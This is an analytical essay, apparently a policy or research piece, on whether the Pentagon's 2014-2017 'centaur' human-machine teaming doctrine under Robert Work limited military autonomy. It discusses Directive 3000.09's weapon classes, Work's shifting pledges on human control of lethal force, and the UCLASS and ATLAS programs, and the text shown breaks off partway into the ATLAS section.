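# Did the Pentagon's centaur doctrine limit military autonomy, or did autonomy outgrow it?

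## What centaur doctrine was

Centaur doctrine is an informal name for the position that the US Department of Defense took on artificial intelligence and robotics in 2014-2016. It held that people teamed with machines would fight better than either alone, and that people would keep the decision to kill. Its chief advocate was Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, the department's second most senior official. Work called it "human-machine teaming" and made it the core of the Third Offset, an effort to regain a military lead that China and Russia were eroding.

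A decade later, the Pentagon is buying cheap drones in quantity and developing uncrewed jets to fly beside its fighters. In Ukraine, software aboard small drones steers them through the last stretch to the target. It is not obvious that the doctrine contributed to any of these developments or slowed them.

### The problem Work wanted to solve

In Pentagon usage, an offset is a way to counter an opponent with larger forces. Work told a California audience in November 2015 that the United States has never tried to match a great power tank for tank or ship for ship, and instead looks for a mix of technology and tactics that makes the numbers matter less (Department of Defense transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*). In the 1950s that meant nuclear weapons small enough for the battlefield, to hold off a larger Soviet army in Europe. The threat lost its force once the Soviet Union had an equally strong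 nuclear arsenal, and in 1973 the department began a research program to find a substitute. The researchers settled on conventional weapons that hit almost exactly where they are aimed. In a December 2015 speech, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work recalled that a 1977 demonstration of the new technology shook Soviet planners. Within five years, he said, the head of the Soviet General Staff thought such weapons were as effective as tactical nuclear ones for stopping a Soviet offensive.

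These precision-guided munitions were the second offset. With the sensors and stealth aircraft that supported them, they helped give the United States about 25 years without a military equal. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's office for long-range assessment, had forecast in 1993 that rivals would catch up in guided weapons. By 2014, Work believed they were close to doing so.

Military equality would leave the United States at a disadvantage, because its wars would take place near the opponent's home, as Greg Grant, Work's former special assistant, told Manea (2025) in *Interview with Greg Grant*. In a war over Taiwan, China could use all its forces from nearby, while American forces would have to cross the Pacific and crowd into a few ports and airfields within reach of Chinese missiles. They would always be outnumbered there, so any advantage had to come from something other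 than numbers. Military planners call this obstacle anti-access/area denial. The opponent uses long-range missiles to keep American forces out of a region, and equally modern forces to fight the ones that get in. Work added that American forces would have to do all this under cyberattack and radio jamming. He cited eastern Ukraine, where commanders had reported that Russian artillery hit them within minutes after they switched on a radio.

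Chuck Hagel, then defense secretary, announced the Third Offset in November 2014. Over the next year the department looked for technologies that might supply the missing advantage. A revived version of the 1973 research program looked at the long term, and the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, studied autonomy. The board's members believed that artificial intelligence had reached a turning point but conceded they could not prove it. The central hypothesis, according to Grant, was that the more AI and autonomy a military could put into its battle network (the sensors, command posts and weapons that it links together), the greater its possible advantage. Work described the next step as war games, experiments and demonstrations to find out whether the idea was sound.

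The funding request was modest. *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (Sadler, 2016) put it at $18 billion over five years, including $3 billion for teaming people with machines. The $3.6 billion for 2017 was less than 1 percent of that year's defense budget.

### Five building blocks

Work divided the idea into five parts, and the December 2015 speech has his fullest account of them.

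Learning machines had two jobs. The first was to sort through satellite data so that analysts knew where to look, and to pick up early signs of covert moves such as Russia's use of unmarked soldiers. The second was to react faster than a person can. When the crew of an EA-18, a jamming aircraft, met an unfamiliar signal, they could not counter it in flight. After they returned, specialists reproduced and studied the signal, and a response might follow some time later. Two programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to let the machine work out a response during the same flight.

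In Work's scheme, human-machine collaboration meant machines helping people make better decisions. His favorite example was the F-35 fighter, whose computers combine data from all around the aircraft and display the result inside the pilot's helmet. The word "centaur" applies to this part of the scheme and comes from chess, where a "centaur" player takes advice from software but makes the final decision on each move. Work liked to cite a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat a field of grandmasters and machines. Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, gave "centaur warfighting" as another name for the Pentagon's idea.

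Assisted human operations covered simpler aids, which Work compared to a car's lane-departure warning. He mentioned wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. He distinguished these operations from "enhanced" human operations, which he said would need a much broader debate.

Human-machine combat teaming put crewed and uncrewed machines on the same mission. The Army was already pairing its Apache helicopter with the Gray Eagle drone, and the Navy its P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton. Work wanted to go much further. A single drone could need several operators at the time, and he looked forward to one mission commander directing a whole swarm.

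The last block was network-enabled weapons, which would share information and keep functioning under jamming and cyberattack. Engineers were modifying one existing bomb, for instance, to find its target without GPS. Work also sketched how such weapons might use all the other blocks at once. In his example, a ship's crew fires seven missiles at an enemy flotilla. One climbs high, observes the flotilla's defenses and detects something that is not in its library of known defenses. It sends the observation over the network to a learning machine, which generates a possible change of tactics. The mission commander considers the suggestion and alters the software of the next seven missiles before they launch. Work admitted that many people in his own department doubted that anyone could perfect such a network or protect it.

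He used two terms for this block, although they mean different things in Pentagon policy. In the December speech he described "network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons", the same wording as in Sadler's list, and shortly afterwards summed them up as "autonomous weapons". He had also used the shorter term in November.

Work wanted to keep people in the team largely because he thought it would help win wars. He argued that automated systems run on algorithms that engineers built from old data, while a thinking opponent keeps changing strategy. He also expected authoritarian governments to distrust their own soldiers and pursue full automation, and he was confident that Americans who had grown up with computers and in a democracy would outfight them. Separately, he believed that only humans should decide to use lethal force, except in defense against attacks too fast for a person to counter. Breaking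 Defense's *Centaur Army*, an article on the November speech, noted that the centaur model would not apply to missile-defense lasers and cybersecurity, which would have to run without a human in the middle.

### How the Pentagon classes weapons

The official vocabulary comes from Directive 3000.09, whose current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is.

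A semi-autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. With a homing missile, for example, a pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself to the target. The software may find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in, as long as a person decides what to attack. The class also includes missiles that lock on after launch, but crews must use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on.

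The operator may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, rather than a single object, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case where this rule is hard to apply. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that a human chose.

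An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radars. It arguably meets the definition, according to Just Security. Senior officials must approve certain weapons of this class before development and again before fielding.

The directive's autonomous class includes a subclass called operator-supervised autonomous weapons. These weapons select and engage targets by themselves, but a person watches and can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. The standard example is a warship's automatic air defense. Once the crew switches a system like the US Navy's Phalanx gun to automatic, it tracks incoming missiles and fires on them without waiting for an order, but the crew can stop it.

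The same hardware can fall into different classes depending on how people use it. The American company Anduril makes the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission cycle while an operator only supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on every target. Just Security therefore describes the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon in practice.

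Outside the Pentagon, people more often speak of a loop, meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each engagement. With a human "on the loop", the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security roughly matches the first to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones, but the fit is loose. Someone who fires a homing missile has approved the engagement but may be unable to call the missile back, so "in the loop" describes only the decision to fire. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a requirement, as Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

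### What was there before

Ashton Carter, a deputy secretary before Work, issued the directive containing these rules in November 2012, two years before Hagel announced the Third Offset. A report from that month by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes a definition of "autonomous weapon system" that differs from the 2023 one only in using "human operator" instead of "operator". When the department reissued the directive in January 2023, the official in charge told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a further update within 90 days. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a hurried revision might cut back testing or human judgment over the use of force.

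Automated weapons also existed well before 2014. The Harpy was about two decades old by then, and the Phalanx was older. Work pointed to Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where incoming rockets will land and doesn't fire at those that would hit empty ground. "The machine makes those decisions," he said, and he expected the practice to continue.

Before the doctrine appeared, the Pentagon already had weapons that could choose their own targets and a policy for classifying and approving them, so the doctrine's effect is hard to isolate. If a weapon designed after 2014 waits for a human decision, the reason may be the 2012 directive, the limits of the software, or a commander's caution rather than the doctrine.

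The centaur doctrine may have constrained the Pentagon, leading officials to design, buy or field some weapon differently. It may have left the weapons unchanged but made the public, technology companies and allies more willing to accept them, because officials promised that a human would decide. Or later weapons may have outgrown the doctrine by taking over tasks it had reserved for people. More than one of these can be true. The doctrine could have held back one program and only made another more acceptable, and both programs could still have outgrown it by 2026.

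## The limits the doctrine stated and what they left open

Robert Work and Ashton Carter, by then defense secretary, stated the doctrine's rule in speeches and interviews between 2015 and 2017. Some versions were stricter than others, so a later weapon can break one version while satisfying another.

### What Work promised, and to whom

In November 2015, Work told the Reagan National Defense Forum that a cyberattack calls for a learning machine that can help solve the problem at once (GCN, 2015). When he stated the general principle a month later at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he said that only humans should decide to use lethal force, but he made an exception for defense at machine speed.

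He made his most categorical statement to a general audience, at a Washington Post event on 30 March 2016. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," he said, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. He allowed an exception only for things that move faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare (jamming an enemy's radio and radar signals and protecting one's own). He also admitted that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" autonomous machines.

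Work gave a longer list of exceptions at the Army association's convention in October 2016, when someone asked him about letting autonomous systems make lethal decisions without a human in the loop. He said machines would have to make the final decision in cyberattacks, electronic attacks and heavy salvos of guided missiles, according to the Department of Defense transcript, *Remarks to the Association of the U.S. Army Annual Convention*. In every offensive operation he could think of, he said, machines would empower the human, and people would decide on lethality, campaign design and tactics. Carter was blunter that month and promised that a human being would always be in charge of the decision to use force, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited*.

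Work explained the missile exception at the Brookings Institution on 5 December 2016. He said the Navy's Aegis combat system has had an automatic setting since 1986, because a crew cannot plot 60 missiles by hand when they arrive at two or three times the speed of sound. He called this a tightly prescribed defensive operation. For any offensive use of lethal force, he said, a human would make the decision and the machine would carry it out. Brookings published the transcript as *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016).

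In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work said he did not think the United States would ever build a completely autonomous robot that uses lethal force. He said human beings would always make the offensive decisions, but added that people would need to check again in 30 years. He also expected authoritarian rivals to accept fewer restrictions than the United States, and told a Brookings audience that this was "something that we have to watch". He left open what the Pentagon would do if a rival gained an advantage that way.

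### Three limits in one pledge

"Lethal authority" covers several decisions, which different people can make at different times. Work's statements contain three separate limits:

1. **A human chooses the target.** At Brookings, Work said that the human designates the targets and sets the priorities. In the strict sense, a person has picked out an individual object or a particular group of objects before the weapon attacks.
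2. **A human directs the machines.** People give the machines their task, their area and their rules, and decide on tactics. Work's promise to the Army about campaign design and tactics belongs here, and so does his hope that one mission commander could run a whole swarm.
3. **A human authorizes lethal force.** A person with the authority to do so decides that the attack will go ahead. This was the core of the March 2016 pledge.

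A weapon can stay within one of these limits and exceed another. A commander who orders drones to destroy any artillery in a valley has authorized force without choosing a target. A pilot may approve a drone's shot after software has picked out the target aircraft and the drone has planned its own approach.

Work never specified how close the human decision had to be to the explosion. Launching a weapon authorizes force in a loose sense, but the stricter sense requires a person to approve one particular shot, knowing what it will hit.

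The limit on choosing targets was just as flexible. At Brookings, Work described how the air group commander of the carrier Lexington ordered his pilots during the Pacific war to attack an enemy carrier or, if they couldn't find one, a battleship, heavy cruiser, destroyer or auxiliary ship, in that order. Work said that autonomous machines would get similar orders, with a ranked list of seven choices and the instruction "Go out and hit one of them." He regarded this as human control because the machine could not choose a target outside the list. But the Lexington's pilots still had to find a ship and judge what it was. If a machine flies the mission, software does both, and no person has chosen the particular ship it attacks.

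### Autonomous or semi-autonomous

After 2015, the last of Work's building blocks, networked weapons, was still described as both semi-autonomous and autonomous. Sadler, a Navy captain, listed it as "semi-autonomous" in October 2016, while Work spoke of "better autonomous weapons" at Brookings that December. An undated essay by Work, in *Algorithmic Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks*, again uses the phrase "network-enabled autonomous weapons".

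Work's promise not to give machines lethal authority is consistent with a plan to build more semi-autonomous weapons, since people would still choose the targets. But if the Third Offset was a plan to build autonomous weapons, he was asking for machines that choose their own targets, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

Work's examples mostly support the milder reading. In the salvo he described in December 2015, the ship's crew had already picked the enemy flotilla, and the missiles shared data on its defenses. That can be semi-autonomous even if each missile selects its own ship, because the crew chose the group. Work may have used "autonomous" as shorthand for any clever weapon. The ranked list from the Lexington is harder to reconcile with the milder reading. Either way, the name of the building block does not show whether a project under it left the choice of target to humans.

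### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive's rule is about design, so it requires a weapon to leave room for judgment. The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the plural "levels" suggests that the right amount varies from one weapon to another. The judgment also concerns the use of force, which is broader than choosing a target. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, reviewers check that people can exercise judgment both in planning its use and in employing it. A commander could therefore make every judgment hours before the attack, by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. The directive does not require a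 person to approve each engagement.

The rules around the standard still give it some force. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Commanders are responsible for using the weapon in accordance with the law of war.

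Work's exceptions closely match those in the directive, which does not cover cyber tools. The directive also exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review. These include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Work's pledge on offensive lethal force was stricter than the directive. He promised that a human would make every offensive decision to kill, whereas the directive permits a weapon that selects its own targets during an attack if senior officials approve it. The department reissued the directive in 2023 without adding Work's pledge.

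### Three drones

Three imaginary drones show how much room this leaves. All of them carry a warhead and hunt tanks.

The first of three drones homes in on a tank that its operator has marked on live video. The second flies to an area marked on a map and attacks any tank it finds there. The third also searches for tanks, but when it finds one, it sends its operator a picture and waits for approval. If the radio link drops, it attacks without approval.

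| Drone | Does a human choose the target? | Does a human direct the machine? | Does a human authorize lethal force? | Class under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes on a marked tank | Yes | Yes | Yes, for that tank | Semi-autonomous |
| Searches a box for any tank | No, only a type and an area | Yes, in advance | Only for the search as a whole | Autonomous |
| Waits for approval, fires if the link drops | Only while the link works | Yes, but only in advance once the link drops | For each shot while the link works, then only in advance | Autonomous, because one of its modes is |

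In the case of the drone with the marked tank, a person has chosen the tank and decided to destroy it, even if software does all the flying in the last seconds, perhaps after the radio link has failed. But if the software loses the tank behind some trees, it could lock on to another vehicle that the operator never chose. The operator's control over what the drone hits therefore depends on how well the software tracks the chosen target.

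The drone with the box breaks the strict limit on choosing targets. Under the directive, a model of tank is too general to be a "specific target group", so the weapon counts as autonomous and needs senior review. Work's ranked list would still permit it.

Work described two weapons of roughly this kind in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), and the Pentagon fielded only one of them. That was an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which the Navy introduced in the early 1980s. If the missile reached the expected position and found nothing, it searched the area that the target ship could have reached since launch. The Navy never used it in combat. After the 1991 war with Iraq, the military developed LOCAAS, a small weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy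 anything that matched its library of targets. Tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over a larger area or a longer search. A data link would have let a person check the target, but it would have added cost and given the enemy a new weakness to attack.

While the last drone's radio link works, a person approves every shot, and an official could truthfully call it a human-in-the-loop weapon. When the link fails, it operates like the drone with the box. Work's exception for speed does not cover this, because the operator is absent rather than too slow. Jamming alone would remove the human from the decision, and Work expected American forces to face jamming.

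The directive does not forbid this drone either. Senior officials would have to review it, since they review any weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The rule about breaking off an attack would apply if the drone strayed outside the time or area its commander intended. But if the commander knew about the setting and wanted the drone to fire after losing contact, the attack would be within those intentions.

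### Work after the Pentagon

Work left office in July 2017. In an April 2020 CNAS webinar with Paul Scharre, whom he described as one of the directive's main authors, he said the Pentagon does not delegate a life-or-death decision to a machine "on its own" (CNAS, *Transcript from Military AI Applications*, 2020). He added that a machine might carry out an attack entirely by itself, as long as a person had ordered it and decided which target, type of target or group of targets to attack. Because choosing a type of target is enough, this condition allows the drone with the box. Work relied on accountability instead, arguing that a machine is not a moral agent, so the commander who employs it answers for its mistakes.

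By then Work was also vice chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel created by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. In its interim findings, the panel had already urged the military to look at concepts for autonomous operations in light of what rivals were doing, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In January 2021 the panel's draft report opposed a ban on AI-powered autonomous weapons. Work expected them to make fewer mistakes than people and so reduce casualties from misidentified targets. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) quotes him as saying there was a "moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis".

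NSCAI kept the recommendation in its final report that March because it thought Russia or China would probably not honor a commitment to a ban, according to The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021). Its humanitarian argument was that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law of war, provided that people designed, tested and used them properly.

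Work set out evidence for his hypothesis in the April 2021 CNAS paper. Misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, according to an analysis he cited, and human operators made most of those errors. He also cited the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose overloaded commanders shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Neither example shows that a machine choosing its own targets would make fewer mistakes than people do. For the Vincennes, Work suggested software that combines and processes data better, which a human commander could use without giving up the decision to fire.

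Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* reversed his moral argument, suggesting that the imperative might be to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly. Such a rule would still allow the tank-hunting drones, at least when their software looks for vehicles rather than crews, but it would restrict a weapon built to find infantry much more tightly.

The paper mainly proposed seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions. Under Work's principles, only humans may decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill, which includes activating a weapon that picks its own targets. Humans remain responsible, and whoever authorizes an attack must know enough about the weapon, the intended target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon may then complete the attack without further oversight, within limits of space and time. Having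 a human in or on the loop is "discretionary, not mandatory". In Work's view, an attack meets the standard of appropriate human judgment if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

He defended this by citing an American bomb used in Iraq in 2003. It steers itself over a group of armored vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own target within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators. He argued that requiring live supervision in every case might even push commanders back to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. This is a convincing argument against supervising every step. But it offers little support for a drone that searches for its own tank, because a person has already selected the group of vehicles the bomb falls on, which makes the bomb semi-autonomous.

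Work was still interested in teams of people and machines. A concept paper that CNAS (2020) published four months before the principles called for human-machine collaboration and combat teaming, and for training the force to trust autonomous functions. In Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), he pointed to a Pentagon war game in which less experienced officers with AI beat veterans without it. As Axios described the game, no side consisted of machines alone, so it could show that software helps officers but not that officers improve on the software. Axios also doubted that commanders would feel free to reject a machine's advice in a war fought at the speed of AI. Work had addressed a similar worry at Brookings in 2016, when he said that a military whose commanders merely obey the machine might as well go automatic.

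Robert Work mostly spelled out the doctrine's limit on authorization rather than abandoning it. He had told Eliason that a machine might use lethal force "at the behest of the human", and under the 2021 principles this means that a person knowingly starts the attack. He had already loosened the limit on choosing targets by December 2016, with the Lexington's list, well before he joined the AI commission.

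His real change of position was on the line between offense and defense. In 2016 he accepted machines making the final lethal decision only when an attack came too fast for people. The 2021 principles have no such restriction, and some of their examples are weapons that go out and search for targets. A listener at the Washington Post event would reasonably have concluded that the drone with the box was ruled out, since it doesn't need superhuman speed. Under the 2021 principles, an officer may launch that drone if they understand what it does and keep it within lawful bounds.

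## How to tell whether a doctrine changed what was bought

Even if Work's promise left room for a drone that hunts its own targets, people below him may have applied it more strictly than he did. A program manager who had heard only the March 2016 version might have dropped an idea or added an approval step. The doctrine constrained the Pentagon if it led anyone to cancel, redesign or delay a weapon, or kept anyone from proposing one. Nobody can observe what the department would have built without the promise, so the evidence has to come from budgets, solicitations and the reasons officials gave at the time.

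### What each answer predicts

If the doctrine constrained what the Pentagon bought, contracts should require features that keep a human in control even though they add expense, weight or delay. Examples include a radio link that survives jamming, a screen on which the operator approves each shot, and software that sends the drone home when the link fails. The best evidence would be two versions of one design, the earlier without the safeguard and the later with it, plus a document giving the doctrine as the reason for the change. Evidence that officials left out a capability on principle after it had worked in tests would be nearly as good.

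The label "semi-autonomous" came close to being such a requirement. *Wargaming and Requirements Effort to Incorporate Third Offset Strategy* (Ierardi, 2016), a March 2016 briefing by a general on the Joint Staff, listed the doctrine's fifth building block as "semi-autonomous weapons" hardened against electronic warfare. If the Pentagon had written that term into its requirements, as the directive defines it, builders would have had to leave the choice of target to an operator. But the briefing slide was not binding, and Work himself used the term loosely.

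If the doctrine served only to reassure people, officials would rewrite press statements and public notices to repeat that a human decides, while engineers kept working to the same requirements.

Showing that weapons outgrew the doctrine requires an early program with a definite limit and a later one without it, because a weapon that never had the limit can't have outgrown it.

Weapons that nobody proposed are the hardest to count, because an engineer who expects a refusal doesn't write a proposal for historians to find. A lack of records showing that the doctrine blocked a weapon is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't limit what was bought. The evidence is stronger where officials explained a decision at length and gave other reasons.

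Work himself wanted more autonomy. Grant, his former aide, told Manea that Work was "early, and insistent" in pushing autonomy deeper into the force, and that the Army in particular was slow to accept it. Work used to say it was stupid to send a soldier through a door first when a robot could go. If the Pentagon had few autonomous weapons when he left, that could mean officials kept his promise about lethal force, or equally that he failed to get the machines he asked for.

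### Rival causes

Several other things can keep a person in charge of a weapon, or keep an armed drone out of the budget.

| Cause | How it imitates constraint | What would point to the doctrine instead |
|---|---|---|
| Immature technology | Engineers keep an operator because the software confuses trucks with tanks | The operator stays after the software has passed its tests |
| Service culture | Officers prefer the crewed aircraft and ships they grew up with | The service welcomes unarmed drones and resists only those that choose targets |
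| Budgets | Officials drop an armed drone to save money | They drop it although it costs less than the alternative |
| Law of war | Lawyers want a commander who can tell soldiers from civilians | The limit also applies where there are no civilians nearby, such as a battle in mid-ocean |
| The 2012 directive | Designers include an operator to avoid the senior review | The limit is stricter than the directive and appears only after 2014 |

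Pentagon leaders rejected the LOCAAS munition well before Work became deputy secretary. A similar rejection in 2017 would have looked like a result of the centaur doctrine, so one could easily credit the doctrine with caution that had other sources.

The effect of service culture is harder to establish. For *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a study by RAND, a research organization that the Pentagon often commissions, Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) interviewed people who had worked on the effort. Some described strong resistance from the armed services, which feared that spending on new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. Jim McCarthy, a retired officer who had handled the matter for the Navy, disagreed. He said the Navy accepted the argument for modernization but had to maintain its existing fleet and pay for programs already under way,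 which left little money for anything new unless it gave up an existing mission. A program's cancellation alone therefore doesn't show whether a service was attached to old hardware or short of money.

### What the money bought

The $18 billion five-year plan that went to Congress in February 2016 is the best measure of what the doctrine's backers could get. According to The Diplomat's *New US Defense Budget* (2016), the Pentagon wanted $3 billion each for human-machine collaboration and teaming, countering anti-access weapons, and submarine and undersea work. It also wanted $1.7 billion for cyber and electronic warfare, $500 million for guided munitions, and $500 million for wargames and tests of new concepts.

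These sums come to $11.7 billion. Inside Defense reported that more than $6 billion of the plan was for classified capabilities, which explains most of the gap between the $11.7 billion and the plan's total. Teaming made up about a sixth of the whole plan, or a quarter of the part the Pentagon described publicly. Its share could be higher if some classified projects also paired people with machines.

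Spread evenly, $3 billion over five years is $600 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $72 billion that Carter proposed for all research and development in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2017). In December 2015, Breaking Defense (2015) put the Third Offset's share of the 2017 budget at up to $15 billion, about four times the $3.6 billion that the Pentagon requested two months later.

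The category was also broad, and the published total doesn't separate decision aids from robots or show how much went to armed systems. The Pentagon didn't publish a figure for spending on keeping humans in control of lethal force.

Work said he wasn't ready to buy much. In Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef Work Details 2017 Budget* (2016), he explained that the department needed another year of thinking before it made "any firm bets". Until then, it would prepare as many demonstrations as possible and let the next administration choose. One candidate was Perdix, a drone small enough to hold in one hand, with electronics from a commercial cellphone. An aircraft could drop 30 of them near enemy air defenses, where they would form a network. Work said the department had tested this successfully. But at Brookings that December, he said it had deliberately seeded advances in unmanned systems and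 autonomous weapons without the "tails", the later funding to sustain them.

Work did name two large weapons programs that fitted the strategy, the F-35 and the Air Force's new long-range bomber. The Pentagon had conceived both before the Third Offset, so they fail the counterfactual test. The Strategic Capabilities Office has the same problem, because Carter founded it in August 2012, before the Third Offset. It found new uses for existing weapons, such as turning the SM-6 air-defense missile against ships. The office was already looking for quick ways to counter China, though the Third Offset probably helped it grow.

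Gentile and colleagues concluded that the Third Offset, in the short time it lasted, produced no set of capabilities that offset China's or Russia's. They still judged it a success because many of its ideas reappeared in the 2018 National Defense Strategy and because it brought the Pentagon closer to Silicon Valley. They conceded that nobody can prove a direct link to the 2018 strategy, though they thought Work's contribution was significant. Much of their evidence comes from interviews with people who ran the effort and had reason to think well of it. They did not measure success by whether humans stayed in charge of lethal force.

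The panel of senior officials that Work had set up to push the Third Offset through the department didn't last long either. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired it once, and it last met in June or July 2018. Participants thought the panel had done its job, since the new strategy treated China as a competitor and gave AI a prominent place. Work had fought hardest for those parts of his program inside the Pentagon. No comparable body supported his pledge about lethal force, which he mostly gave in answer to outsiders' questions.

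Research on teaming is also evidence, because a Pentagon that believed in centaurs would want to know what makes them work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined the military's research in two companion reports, one on budgets and technology and one on strategy. The strategy report, *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, placed effective human-machine teaming at the core of applications that help forces coordinate and increase their endurance. It also listed teaming, the doctrine's central idea, among the knowledge gaps that the United States should fill in the short term. This suggests that Work's claim that teams would beat machines alone went beyond what research had shown. It doesn't show that the Pentagon neglected the subject, because a gap can remain despite plenty of spending.

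Even a large budget for studying trust would be weak evidence that the doctrine limited autonomy. Such research can support human control by teaching operators when to overrule a machine, but it can also aim to make them comfortable leaving more to the machine. Telling which would require reading the individual projects and checking whether anyone changed a weapon because of the results.

### The Navy's carrier drone

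The most tempting example of constraint is the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike system, or UCLASS, which the Navy never built. It was to be a drone that flew from aircraft carriers, gathered intelligence and carried weapons. In late 2015, while Work, the doctrine's chief advocate, was giving his speeches on human control, he canceled the armed drone and turned the program into a flying fuel tanker.

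Work later told Aerospace America why. Three camps had argued over the aircraft for six years, he said. Some wanted an expensive stealthy bomber that could get through modern air defenses. The White House preferred a less stealthy aircraft with longer range for hunting terrorists, and the Navy wanted one that would keep watch around the carrier. Work asked military leaders what they really needed, and they answered "stealth". He then asked how fast they could build a drone as stealthy as the F-35C, the carrier version of the F-35. They told him it would take longer than speeding up purchases of the F-35C.

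So he bought the F-35C faster and chose a drone the Navy could afford. The carriers' F/A-18 fighters spent much of their time refueling other aircraft, and a tanker drone would free them for combat. He doesn't mention human control over weapons in his account.

Other accounts from the time also cite money as a reason the Navy replaced UCLASS with a tanker. "We don't have enough money," a senior defense official said in Breaking Defense's *Good-Bye, UCLASS; Hello, Unmanned Tanker, More F-35Cs In 2017 Budget* (2016). Military & Aerospace Electronics (2016) blamed tight budgets and development problems. The Navy received $434.7 million for UCLASS in 2016 and asked for $89 million for the tanker in 2017.

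The longer-term saving was less dramatic. According to *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the Navy had planned to invest over $3 billion in UCLASS through 2022 and now planned to invest over $2 billion in the tanker through 2021. But the stealthy bomber that some officials wanted might have cost much more than the old plan allowed. Four companies had drawn up preliminary designs for an aircraft mainly for surveillance, and GAO had warned in 2015 that the Navy would probably have to revisit the designs, technology and funding if it chose a strike aircraft instead.

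GAO also found that the argument over the drone's role had delayed the main development contract by about three years, from 2014 to 2017. The argument was about surveillance and strike, and if Work's figure of six years is right, it began around 2009, long before the doctrine. So although a doctrine that limited autonomy could cause delays, this one is weak evidence that the doctrine did.

Human control seems unlikely to have been an unstated motive for canceling the strike drone. Work was telling audiences that machines would not make offensive decisions to kill, and the cancellation would have been an excellent example, so he had no obvious reason to hide such a motive. He had also co-written a report in favor of unmanned combat aircraft in 2007, and he told Aerospace America that a high-end strike drone "would be good" if there were money for it. When the Navy presented its budget, it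 said the tanker would have a "limited strike" capability, correcting the official who had called it unarmed.

The doctrine didn't require the Pentagon to cancel UCLASS. An armed carrier drone could have been limited to attacking targets that an operator had chosen, which would have made it semi-autonomous and a good partner for crewed fighters. The Breaking Defense reporter saw it that way and asked whether giving up UCLASS contradicted the Third Offset's emphasis on autonomy and teaming. The official pointed to the new bomber and to other unmanned projects, some of which didn't appear in the public budget. He didn't suggest that the doctrine had influenced the decision.

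The tanker, later named the MQ-25, could count as human-machine teaming, since it would fly with crewed fighters and extend their range. Work said that getting drones into the carrier's air wing would let the Navy move to an unmanned future "when and if the time was right". The definition was so broad that the Pentagon could have bought either aircraft and claimed to be following the doctrine.

### The Army's targeting system

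The ATLAS program is a rare case in which we can compare a text before and after public alarm. In February 2019 the Army invited companies to submit ideas for the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, which would help the crews of tanks and other ground combat vehicles find and aim at targets. Inside Defense reported that the Army wanted a system that could "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than the manual process. Defense Daily's *Army Holding Industry Day In March For New Autonomous Weapon Targeting Program* also quoted the Army's phrase "autonomous target acquisition technology".

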